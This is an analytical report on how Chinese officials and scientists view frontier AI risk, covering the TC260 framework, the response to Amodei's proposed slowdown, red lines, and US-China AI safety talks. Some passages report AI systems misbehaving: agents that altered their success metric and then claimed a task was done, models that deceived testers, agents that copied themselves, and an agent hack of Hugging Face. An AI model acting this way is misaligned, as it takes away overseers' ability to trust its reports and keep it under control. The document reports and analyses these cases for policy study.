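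The national-security think tanks fear AI and are also suspicious of the United States. Li Yan directs research on technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which foreign analysts generally link to Chen's ministry. In a 2025 interview summarised in *AI Safety in China #23*, she warned that people could lose control of self-learning AI. She also feared that uncertainty about technology would lead the great powers to misjudge one another, and that without crisis management their confrontation could get out of control. The civilian scholar Xiao Qian argues much the same. But Li spent a good part of the interview accusing Washington of using ideologically slanted models for "cognitive warfare", and of trying to contain China as it once contained the Soviet Union and Japan.

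Chinese diplomats have warned the United Nations about the risk of escalation. In September 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, a vice minister of foreign affairs, told the Security Council that major powers should prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. A year later Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid strategic miscalculation. Civilian scholars describe the same dangers, but the diplomats direct their warnings at governments in general.

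### Replies to a call for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier". He wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that without limits this could go beyond people's ability to understand and control it. According to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), he said the plan would "require cooperation with China". But he wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and continued to support export controls on advanced chips.

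The foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run tabloid Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. Both replies are about Amodei's motives and do not address whether he was right about the technology.

TC260 published version 3.0 within days of the essay, but not as a reply. It releases the framework during China's annual cybersecurity week and must have written most of the text earlier. This makes its warning more useful as evidence, because a committee under the internet regulator had reached a similar view of self-improving AI without Amodei persuading it. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that Amodei and the Chinese government had "more common ground than people might assume".

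An interviewer on state television raised the proposal with Wen, saying that the head of an American technology company wanted AI developers to slow down and had even called China's lead in AI a risk to US national security. Wen called this argument "one-sided" (片面) and said that Chinese progress was not necessarily connected to American security. He didn't discuss whether slower training would be safer. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) printed English excerpts of the interview without this exchange, but kept his appeal for major countries to trust and learn from one another. The editors may have cut the exchange for length, but the omission makes Wen sound more conciliatory in English than he did on Chinese television.

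Ma Xingjun, an AI safety researcher at Fudan University, came closest to answering Amodei's argument. He spoke to the Shanghai news site The Paper for *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* (2026) ("When AI starts upgrading itself, how can people keep hold of the steering wheel?"). He said that AI is still essentially a tool and that talk of an AI apocalypse is exaggerated, but he took the worries as a sign that safety must advance together with capability. In his experiments on self-improving AI, a system sometimes reported that it had finished a task when it had instead changed the measure of success. People then struggled to check its long, complicated work and could only ask the AI about it.

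Ma's team is looking for failures that happen perhaps once in 10,000 cases. He admits that this is expensive and may not be profitable. Such failures matter more as agents become more common, because a company whose agents carried out a million tasks a day would see about 100 failures a day.

Some Chinese coverage that month was not hostile to foreign warnings. On 21 September the UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face hack. A local broadcaster in Qingzhou, in Shandong province, ran the story under the headline *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), which asks how countries can work together to keep AI within limits when it oversteps them. Beijing prefers to discuss these risks at the UN, so the same danger was easier to report when the warning came from there than from Anthropic.

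### Political content, social order and dependence on America

The state and the civilian experts warn of many of the same extreme dangers, such as AI escaping control, helping terrorists acquire weapons and making cyberattacks easier. Officials also raise several concerns that scientists such as Yao and Zeng Yi rarely stress.

Version 1.0 includes political risks. It says that AI-generated content can threaten "ideological security", and it has a category of "cognitive" risks, including fake news that interferes in other countries' affairs and social systems. According to Sheehan and Singer, the main purpose of China's binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content, and they don't expect this to change.

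Officials also worry about social order. Version 1.0 warns that AI may change traditional views on employment, fertility and education. Version 2.0 more concretely predicts that demand for traditional labour will fall significantly. Civilian economists such as Cai Fang are also concerned about jobs, but Cai writes about what happens to workers, while TC260 wrote in 2024 about the "stable performance of traditional social order".

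Dependence on the United States is a third concern. One safety risk listed in Version 1.0 is that certain countries may use export restrictions to disrupt the supply of chips, software and tools. Version 3.0 adds "services", which would cover access to closed American models over the internet. Treating supply disruption as a safety risk fits the Chinese word anquan, which means both safety and security. By the framework's logic, a company that replaces American chips with Chinese ones makes its AI more anquan, even if the model behaves exactly as before.

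### What experts say that officials do not

Civilian experts are more willing to propose measures that would hold back Chinese developers. Huang Tiejun signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, Yao and Zhang want delays for models that cross certain thresholds, and Zhou Hui would give the State Council power to suspend dangerous development. Zhou and another legal scholar, Zhang Linghan, also co-wrote an article in *Science* with colleagues including Alibaba and DeepSeek employees. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, they suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because of the extreme risks of misusing open ones, and asked Chinese companies to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about their safety measures.

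A commentary in the business newspaper Economic Observer, *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI starts building itself"), has a detailed answer to the problem that TC260 only asks people to watch. It appeared in July, two months before version 3.0, and proposes different rules for five levels of self-improvement:

1. AI that helps with ordinary research would face no extra limits.
2. AI that optimises something towards a fixed goal would have to run in isolation and keep logs.
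3. AI that suggests its own ideas and changes a model's structure would get limited resources and undergo outside tests.
4. AI that does most of the research would need a special licence and continuous audits.
5. Developers could not, in principle, let AI improve itself fully without supervision. Any experiment at this level would need the strictest safeguards and a joint international assessment.

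The commentary's main proposal is to break the loop by barring the system that designs a new model from also judging it, and by requiring a person to approve every major change before anyone uses the result. It criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for proposing rules based on how capable a model is, without dividing up the process that improves it. The proposal's weak point is the line between its third and fourth levels, which depends on how much of the research AI does. Only the company knows that, and it has a reason to understate it, so the proposal would also give outside bodies real access to the models.

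### Why Beijing gives the warning and rejects it from Amodei

Amodei's remedy came with conditions that no Chinese government was likely to accept, even one that believed the danger was real. Suppose American models are six months ahead and both countries halve their speed. China would need twelve months to reach America's current level. Neither side would have gained in capability, but the leader would keep its advantage for twice as long. If the chip controls also stayed in place, China might fall further behind. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia called AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing wouldn't put at risk after spending years closing the gap.

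The institutions also have different jobs. TC260 tells Chinese companies what to guard against. The foreign ministry responds to foreigners who want to change China's behaviour, and Global Times writes for readers who like to see those foreigners criticised. Each statement serves its institution's purpose, so no official has to reconcile them. America was no more consistent, since Trump called fears of extinction by AI a "hoax" in the same month as Amodei's essay.

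A warning from TC260 also supports more supervision by the Chinese state, whereas Amodei's supports limits that foreigners would help design and check. CNA (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. An official with that view would treat the discovery that agents deceive their testers as a reason for better tests and firmer regulators, with little bearing on whether to stop development.

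These explanations reconcile the two positions, but they don't justify the foreign ministry's reply. If saying that AI's self-improvement might exceed human control is fearmongering, TC260 has done it too. A proposal for an equal slowdown, without the chip controls or the talk of a democratic lead, would show whether Beijing objects to the terms or to slowing down at all. Version 3.0 suggests that Beijing would still be hard to persuade, because it calls innovation and development the "first priority" in the same paragraph that asks for agreed guidelines on catastrophic risks.

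## What do the experts ask for, and have they been heard?

Several of China's leading scientists were asking for international limits on dangerous AI long before version 3.0 of the governance framework. Their main forum is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began in 2023 and brings together prominent computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada. The Shanghai Consensus of July 2025 came from the fourth meeting, and the London statement of April 2026 came from a later one.

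### Red lines for AI

In March 2024 the group met in Beijing and proposed five red lines. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They wrote that no AI system should:

1. copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
2. act to increase its own power and influence unduly
3. substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
4. carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
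5. consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

The fifth line protects the other four, because a model that hides its abilities could pass every test for them. TC260 now says that some models have deceived their testers. OpenAI's agents came close to crossing the fourth line, and may have crossed it, when they hacked Hugging Face. The scientists had no way to set a penalty for crossing any of the lines.

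According to Concordia AI, the signatories of the Shanghai Consensus asked for three things: assurance from developers that their models are safe, commitments to global red lines that others can verify, and more research on AI that is safe by design. The red lines are for behaviour rather than ability, which matters for open-weight models because the Fudan researchers found that agents running on Llama and Qwen could copy themselves when told to. A ban on that ability would outlaw such models, whereas a ban on the behaviour would allow them as long as they copied themselves only with permission. But behaviour is harder to verify because it depends on the situation, so a foreign inspector would need to test the model in many situations and see records of how people use it.

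Shanghai AI Lab has started work on the third request. One of its projects applies formal verification to programs written by AI agents. This method can prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, but not that the agent had the right goal. China and the United States have come closest to meeting the second request with their agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, which they have since extended to other military decisions.

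### A system of tests and alarms under the United Nations

Zeng Yi has a different plan, centred on the United Nations. He and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed it in a November 2025 report for the World Internet Conference, which they led with contributions from around 40 experts. The report warned that AI could threaten "even human survival" and noted that only a small group of countries takes part in testing frontier models across borders. According to Concordia AI's summary, the proposed system would have three parts. Countries would agree on which risks threaten human survival, and jointly restrict the use of AI in sensitive work on missiles and CBRN weapons. They would share testing tools and platforms so that a country that discovered a risk could warn the others. They would also prepare emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments and withdrawing models from use.

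The UN would give a say to countries that can't build frontier AI but would suffer from an accident. It is less suited to emergencies, because the companies that could stop a dangerous model are mostly in China and the United States, and both governments can veto any binding Security Council decision. Zeng's early-warning system could work even if the two governments didn't consent to every step, but his emergency stop would need their consent.

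China's internet regulator organises the conference, so its officials could easily have seen the report. But Concordia found that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and didn't discuss its safety. Concordia concluded that experts, not political leaders, were driving the conference's discussion of extreme risks.

### A law with a stop button

The legal scholar Zhou Hui wants China to abandon the idea that it can develop AI first and regulate it later. He led one of the groups that wrote model AI laws and favours a general law covering AI from design to retirement. It would include the "safety valve" that lets the State Council suspend dangerous AI, with strict conditions to prevent abuse.

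Beijing can already stop a company when it wants to. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, a former China director at the US National Security Council, recalls the crackdown on internet companies that followed a speech by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. So Zhou's law would add less to the state's power than it seems. It would mainly help by setting in advance what evidence should trigger a suspension, because officials might otherwise hesitate to stop a national champion.

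Zhou also argues that a law would help China shape other countries' rules, which probably appeals to Beijing more than warnings about human extinction. So far this argument has not been enough to get a law passed. He admits that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a general AI law, and the national legislature's recent plans have been vaguer than the State Council's 2023 announcement.

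### "Human control" from 2021 to 2026

China's top leader has used a phrase that an expert committee wrote. In its 2021 ethical norms for the science ministry, Xue Lan's committee wrote that developers should "ensure that AI is always under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). The government used the same words in October 2023 in its Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals to other countries. Premier Li Qiang made the same point at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Xi Jinping used the exact phrase with Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to Xinhua's Chinese account of their meeting.

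The meaning of "human control" has changed since 2021, when the phrase followed a list of individual rights to refuse an AI service, leave a conversation with it and halt the system at any time. In November 2025, a government white paper on arms control applied the phrase to weapons. In Shenzhen, Xi spoke of the two countries working together against AI safety risks, which could include an AI that resists being switched off.

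This is the clearest case of experts and leaders sharing wording, but it is still ambiguous because a ministry appointed Xue's committee and published its norms, so officials may have chosen the phrase themselves. The phrase has probably lasted partly because nobody objects to it. Both scientists who fear superintelligence and officials who want the Party to supervise AI companies can use it.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

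Chinese companies have made two sets of safety promises. A few, including Zhipu (now Z.ai), joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised that by the Paris summit in February 2025 they would publish a policy defining intolerable risks and explaining what they would do if a model approached those risks. In October 2025 AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. The framework that three Z.ai employees helped Concordia write came out in November 2026, 21 months after the deadline.

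The domestic pledge of December 2024 is easier to keep because it is vaguer. It doesn't require a company to name a danger level at which it would stop. Its first five promises cover safety teams, testing, data security, the security of computer systems, and openness about models. CAICT has published brief summaries of 43 ways companies carry out the pledge, but the summaries contain little information about any one company.

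The sixth promise originally committed companies to research on the safety of frontier AI, and mentioned agents and robots. According to Concordia AI, the July 2025 update added the prevention of frontier risks, without specifying which ones, and better assessment of misuse in high-risk situations. It also dropped the mention of agents and robots, a year before agents carried out the hack that changed the Chinese debate.

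Chinese companies have made some progress since. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department, and DeepSeek has commissioned an outside test and issued a risk policy. But in May 2026 Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese laboratories' testing for frontier risks was "nowhere near the level" of American laboratories'. He thinks one reason is that Chinese companies already put so much effort into compulsory tests, mostly of content, that they don't add voluntary ones. If he is right, another general pledge would change little, and regulators would do more by replacing some of the content tests with tests for dangerous capabilities.

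### The government talks of 2026

Chinese and American officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. After Trump returned to office in 2025, the second round never got onto the agenda, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Senior members of his administration mocked the idea of AI safety. Gewirtz thinks Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, changed their minds in spring 2026.

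Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and the two governments agreed to restart official talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda.

AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects suggestions from Chinese experts. Xiao Qian called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She preferred technical exchanges on testing, a way to communicate about AI incidents, and exercises in which officials practise responding to an imaginary crisis. The two countries could hold these exercises together or separately.

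Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set conditions for cooperation, saying it should be reciprocal, stick to high-risk issues and include poorer countries. She said China would not accept rules that America had written alone, and warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, the think tank that analysts link to the security ministry, agreed that the risks were global but argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards an effective system, which is close to the closed club of powerful countries that Cai opposes.

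Her warning about open-source models conflicts with Bessent's aim, because the easiest way for a terrorist to get a powerful model is to download one. Some Americans would also leave open-source models out of the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the governments to exchange technical methods without negotiating over open-source policy, export controls or access to American models. Leaving out the hardest subjects makes a meeting easier to hold, but talks that exclude open weights can do little about the danger Bessent named.

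In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, ChinaTalk asked two groups of experts what the talks could achieve. Specialists in US-China relations gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive discussion: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. People involved in Track 2 talks were more hopeful about nearly every topic. They may know better what Chinese participants would accept, or they may overrate the kind of work they do.

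China and the US held their first AI dialogue in September, during the eighth round of their trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trade officials can discuss chips and companies, but they have no authority over the nuclear forces that worry Sun Chenghao and Qi Haotian.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On 26 September the governments announced a separate AI dialogue, with its next round due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Berkowitz (2026) used the name in his headline, *U.S. and China agree to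 "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, so the title doesn't mean that the talks concern machines far more capable than people.

The incident channel is the outcome closest to what Chinese experts had asked for. Xiao had proposed one in May, and Concordia and the two Tsinghua policy centres had held a workshop on crisis coordination the year before. But the governments have not published the details that would make it useful. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue's first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the department in charge but did not name it, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site.

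On 10 November Bessent said that the US and China would share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* had warned that unless agencies can test models, set thresholds and authorise action, leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process".

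Xi asked Trump in Shenzhen for cooperation to keep AI under human control, and Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days before the meeting, Trump's Commerce Department tightened controls on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Neither government seems to have published an account of a November round of talks on AI. On 24 November Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, argued in the Chinese business magazine Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

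### Did the experts cause any of this?

These experts have access to policymakers. Xue advises the State Council, Zheng Nanning lectured the Politburo, and Zhou Bowen chairs the working group on AI safety standards. Their ideas also appear in official texts. For example, the action plan from the 2025 World AI Conference calls for shared platforms for safety testing, safety guidelines for open-source developers, and the exchange of information about threats. The founding document of the government-backed CnAISDA calls for early-warning thresholds for AI that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks".

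Access to officials and shared wording don't prove that the experts have influence, because officials may choose advisers who already agree with them. A better test is whether the government has adopted proposals that would require it to give something up. The table shows the results for seven such proposals.

| Proposal | Supporters | Cost to Beijing | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
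| AI under human control, as a principle | Xue's committee | Very low | Xi uses the same words |
| A channel for AI incidents | Xiao | Low until there is an incident to report | Agreed, but without public details |
| Exchange of testing methods | Xiao | Some loss of secrecy | Planned, according to Bessent |
| Red lines that foreigners can verify | IDAIS signatories | Foreign access to Chinese models | No general agreement |
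| Emergency stops under the UN | Zeng and colleagues | Some authority over Chinese developers | Not adopted |
| Power to suspend dangerous AI, under strict conditions | Zhou Hui | Legal limits on officials, uncertainty for companies | No general AI law |
| Delayed release above agreed thresholds | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Slower spread of Chinese models | A few voluntary steps by companies |

The government has accepted the proposals that are easy to adopt and has not acted on the harder ones. This fits Lee's view that the scientists concerned about frontier risks have much less authority than the security and economic ministries. It would also be normal for new ideas, since governments usually agree on principles before they pass laws.

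Experts sometimes fail to persuade even their own institutions. In July 2025 Yu Xiaohui, CAICT's head, warned publicly that people could misuse advanced AI to make CBRN weapons. Four months later CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety that didn't discuss the subject, an omission that surprised Concordia AI. But in February 2026 CAICT added misuse in dangerous fields to its tests, so Yu's warning may have had a delayed effect.

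One other explanation for the government's growing interest is that the Party was going to regulate AI anyway. Sheehan sees AI policy following the same three stages as China's earlier internet policy. The Party first brought online speech under control, then encouraged companies to spread the technology through the economy, and finally turned to the social side effects. By his account, AI policy reached the third stage in about 2026. New rules on AI's dangers would therefore have been likely at this point whatever Yao and Zeng had said, but the pattern doesn't explain why officials would include self-replication or deception among them.

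The shock of Mythos is another possible cause. It can't explain why TC260 made preventing loss of control a governing principle in September 2025 or set up Zhou Bowen's working group on 20 March 2026, because Anthropic hadn't yet announced the model. It explains the government talks much better, since the two countries agreed to restart them within weeks of the announcement, though the first AI dialogue didn't take place until September. Sheehan's impression is that the Americans were the ones pushing to discuss AI safety, though he says this isn't based on inside information.

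Sheehan also asked people involved in the 2025 framework what its new passages on safety meant. They told him the subject was on the agenda but they didn't yet know what they thought about it. Experts may matter most at this stage, because an official who has just decided that a problem is serious needs proposals quickly, and scientists who have been writing them for years can supply them. If so, experts would influence what the government does about a danger more than whether it worries about it. Drafts of the framework, with a record of who asked for each change, would be much better evidence of their influence than the published versions, but TC260 has not released them.

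### Is Beijing sincere?

Some foreign critics think Chinese talk of AI safety is a diplomatic tactic. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, predicts that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety" and recommends a narrow dialogue and maximum pressure through export controls. Some critics suspect that China wants to slow down the American companies that are ahead of it, others that it wants prestige. A UN-centred system, or the world AI cooperation organisation that Li Qiang proposed to base in Shanghai, would give China a leading role whether or not AI is dangerous.

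CISS replies that China has repeatedly shown it is open to dialogue, and cites the country's policy documents and the Chinese scientists who take part in international discussions. This is a weak answer, because a government that cared only about its reputation would also publish documents and send scientists to meetings.

Gewirtz's account contains a better one, although he doesn't offer it as a defence of Beijing. When the Biden administration first proposed discussing AI safety, Chinese officials gave it "a cold shoulder", partly because they were angry about export controls. If they had seen safety talks as a way to slow America down, they would have welcomed the offer. Gewirtz thinks they eventually agreed because other countries expected the two powers to lead and because they saw little to lose. This history counts against the first suspicion but fits the second rather well.

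The scientists may be sincere even if the government isn't, since many of their warnings were meant for Chinese audiences.

The best evidence of the government's sincerity is acts that an insincere state would avoid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer puts the chance that Beijing is sincere at 50 per cent. If a sincere government would publish a safety framework 90 per cent of the time and an insincere one 80 per cent, seeing the framework should raise the estimate only to about 53 per cent. But if a sincere government would report an embarrassing accident 40 per cent of the time and an insincere one 5 per cent, a single report should raise the estimate from 50 to about 89 per cent.

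Several acts would be costly enough to count:

- **Reporting a Chinese accident.** Beijing would use the new channel to tell Washington about a dangerous failure in a Chinese model before the Americans found out.
- **Stopping a harmful model that isn't valuable technology.** China's planned export controls could be meant to protect trade secrets. Blocking the release of an ordinary model because it was good at designing pathogens would be hard to explain that way.
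- **Giving testers power over companies.** Shanghai AI Lab or CAICT would get the legal right to examine models from Alibaba and DeepSeek before release, and would publish the results with the companies' names.
- **Keeping the channel open in a crisis.** China cut military contacts after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, so leaving the AI channel alone in a similar dispute would mean giving up a familiar way to protest.

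Moonshot made a small sacrifice when it decided to weaken the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the decision is better evidence about the company than about the government.

Fudan University instead calls progress on advanced chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks. Chip sales are easy to count, but they don't show whether either government fears AI. An American official who feared an accident in a Chinese laboratory might refuse to sell the chips for that reason. And when Chinese companies didn't order the Nvidia H200 chips that Washington had agreed to sell, Bessent said this was because China was trying to build its own.
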